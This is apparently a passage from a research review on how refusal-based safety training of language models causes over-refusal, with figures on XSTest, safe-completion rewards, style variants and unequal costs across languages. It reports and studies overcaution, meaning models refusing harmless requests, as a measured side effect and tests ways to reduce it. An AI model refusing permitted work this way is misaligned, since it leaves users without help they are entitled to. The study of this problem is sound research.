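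Training on harmful requests in varied styles, without adding harmless ones, can make a model refuse many harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The training data had roughly 40,000 harmful requests that varied in persona, length, style and wording, all answered with refusals. The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its unsafe answers on three general tests of harmfulness fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Since XSTest doesn't test political persuasion, the model had clearly learned to refuse far more than manipulation, which makes the drop in unsafe answers less impressive as generalization. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style, because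 it had no comparison with uniformly worded requests.

### Adding harmless requests

The most direct way to limit over-refusal is to also train on harmless requests written in the same styles. This kept over-refusal near 1% in the Singlish study, but Llama still refused more on OR-Bench after training on MSafeTemp.

The source of the helpful answers also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general harmless requests to their refusals, first with answers from an existing dataset and then with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and a classifier checked. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the dataset's answers and 5.2% with the model's own. With a second version of the refusal data, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%. Unsafe answers rose modestly when the model's own answers were used.

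They also wrote 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous, covering 18 kinds of misleading wording. These requests sharply reduced over-refusal too. Their effect on safety is less clear, because the paper's text reports fewer unsafe answers but the caption of the matching figure reports more.

Boundary pairs are more precise. A language model turns each harmful request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a message that frightens pensioners out of voting might be paired with a request to explain how pensioners can vote by post. Both are about pensioners voting, so the model being trained has to learn the difference in intent.

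For the harmless requests, training minimises the difference between the new model's word probabilities and the original's:

Σ p₀(w) × log(p₀(w) / p(w)), summed over every possible next word w

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p the new one's. Suppose that the original starts an answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and that refusal training has changed this to 30% and 70%. Treating these as the only two options, the sum is 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 0.79. It is zero when the probabilities match, so training pulls the model back towards its original willingness to answer.

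López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% (507 requests) to 4.2% (64). Correct refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the model failed to refuse 189 of them instead of 125. Avoiding 443 wrongful refusals in exchange for missing 64 more harmful requests is a good trade if the worst outcome is political persuasion, but a poor one if the requests involve weapons. The same generator made the training and test pairs, and the evidence covers one topic and mainly one model. A developer could apply the method to style variants by writing both halves of each pair in the same verse form or dialect, so that intent is the only useful cue for deciding whether to refuse.

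### Changing what the model says when it refuses

Kim and Kim's remedy drops the stock apology, keeps the reason and doesn't change the requests. Other versions of the training data help explain why it works. The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless prompts Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each version.

| Training response to a harmful request | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% |
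| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal phrasings, then the reason | 55% |
| The reason, then a refusal at the end | 60% |
| The reason only | 71% |

The polite opening contains no refusal, but the model trained on it answered almost as few harmless prompts as the one trained on the stock refusal. This supports Kim and Kim's view that an identical opening causes much of the loss. Using 15 phrasings recovered half of the loss, and dropping the refusal recovered all of it. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was 20% with reasons only and 21% with refusals and reasons, so dropping the refusals did not make the model easier to attack. A developer who writes every request in ten styles but answers them all with the same apology would keep the part of the data that Kim and Kim found most harmful.

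OpenAI's safe-completion training goes further by replacing many refusals with partial help. Yuan and colleagues first teach the model three types of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety. Suppose a user asks how to fake café reviews. A complete guide might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1.0, giving a reward of 0.2. Advice on getting real customers to leave reviews might score 0.7 and 1.0, giving the highest reward of the three, 0.7.

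They compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical models. Human reviewers judged pairs of responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful in 30%. Automated grading on about 9,000 prompts showed that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, although its failures tended to be less severe.

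The approach suits requests in unusual styles because the reward depends on what the answer contains. A model that is unsure about a medicines question written in Glaswegian dialect can give general safety information rather than full details or nothing. However, Yuan and colleagues did not test style changes separately, and partial help is still not enough for a nurse who needs the exact dose.

Rewards can also target over-refusal directly. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a score for helpfulness with a score for not refusing.

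### Knowledge, reasoning and style

Most tests show little loss of knowledge from style variants or from changes to the refusals. Hu and colleagues' model trained on prompt variants kept its scores on multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kim found mixed results but no consistent loss. When they trained on reasons alone instead of refusals and reasons together, Llama's MMLU score fell from 52.3 to 46.5, but Mistral's rose from 46.6 to 50.9. Averaged over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the difference was less than one point for both models. This comparison didn't include a model trained without safety data, so it can't show how safety training as a whole affects scores.

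Reasoning may be more fragile, since Llama did worse in mathematics after training on MSafeTemp. López-Ávila and colleagues also describe earlier work in which short, stock refusals restored a reasoning model's safety but considerably weakened its reasoning.

There is little evidence on how style variants affect a model's ability to write in a requested style, although they seem more likely to damage this ability than any other. SafeStyle only slightly reduced the gains from training on harmless poems, but it adds very few safety examples. A better test would have models write harmless poems, letters and dialect dialogue before and after training, and have readers judge both quality and style. It should include dark pieces such as murder ballads, which models are most likely to refuse.

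### Unequal costs across languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tests whether safety training reduces helpfulness equally across languages. It compares four released models with copies that had the refusal direction removed. Each pair answered 300 borderline but harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is how often the judge chose the modified copy's answer, so a figure above 50% means the safety-trained model was less helpful overall.

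The table gives the drop in performance in English, the average drop across the other five languages, and the gap between the two in percentage points. Because judges may favour longer answers, the last column repeats the comparison using only pairs of similar length.

| Model | English | Other languages | Gap | Gap at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
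| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Users of languages other than English lost more from safety training in only two of the four models, although Yoon and colleagues conclude that this happens consistently. Even for those two, the safety-trained version won most comparisons in every language on average, though its advantage was smaller outside English. The copies it was compared with may also be slightly damaged, since the safety-trained models scored up to 4.8 points higher on general multilingual tests and never more than 0.8 lower.

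The gap for Gemma and Qwen2.5 seems related to safety, since on 300 ordinary instructions it shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Refusals explained most of the gap on OR-Bench-Hard. On the easier sets, both versions usually answered, but the safety-trained one tended to give less practical or less complete information, which a count of refusals would miss.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's safety training fails to take effect outside English, which would spare users of other languages its side effects. Their safety test gives this little support, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and 3.5% to 10.2% in the other languages.

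Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, adding 20,000 English safety examples to one and 20,000 additional ordinary instructions to the other. The penalty was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so it was largest for users of the language in the safety data. If the same holds for style, adding refusals in a dialect could shift the penalty onto its speakers. The study tested no dialects, so a developer would have to compare how the model responds to harmless users of each dialect before and after training.

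### The cost of data and computing

Writing variants with a language model takes few resources, but some of the variants fail. When López-Ávila and colleagues used a model to write a refusal for each harmful request, one attempt left 8,009 requests (19.9%) without a usable refusal. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 79 (0.2%). They trained each model on a single GPU. Kim and Kim needed only 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, though a much larger model had to rewrite the responses for every version.

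Automated checking is also cheap. Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a model label refusals. At that price, checking 10,000 variants once would cost about $3. Human checking costs far more. A fluent speaker who spends one minute on each variant needs nearly 17 hours to check 1,000, and a developer needs such a speaker for every dialect. Skipping human checking is risky, as the disputed "benign" labels in MSafeTemp showed.

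Adversarial search needs fewer people but more compute. One replication of latent adversarial training ran 16 search steps for every four updates. If a search step and an update each take about one forward and backward pass, that is 20 passes instead of four, or five times the compute for the same harmful examples. Searching for actual strings of text takes far more compute.

Training on ten versions of every request means ten times as many harmful examples, so one pass through them could take more computing than an adversarial search around the original requests. The difference matters little for small models, since training Llama 3 8B costs under ten dollars with either latent adversarial training or MixAT.

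A developer can inspect a set of style variants and reuse the requests for the next model, but has to repeat the search for each model because it depends on that model's activations during training. The responses are harder to reuse than the requests. López-Ávila and colleagues got much less over-refusal when they trained a model on answers it had written itself, so each new model may need new answers and another round of checks.
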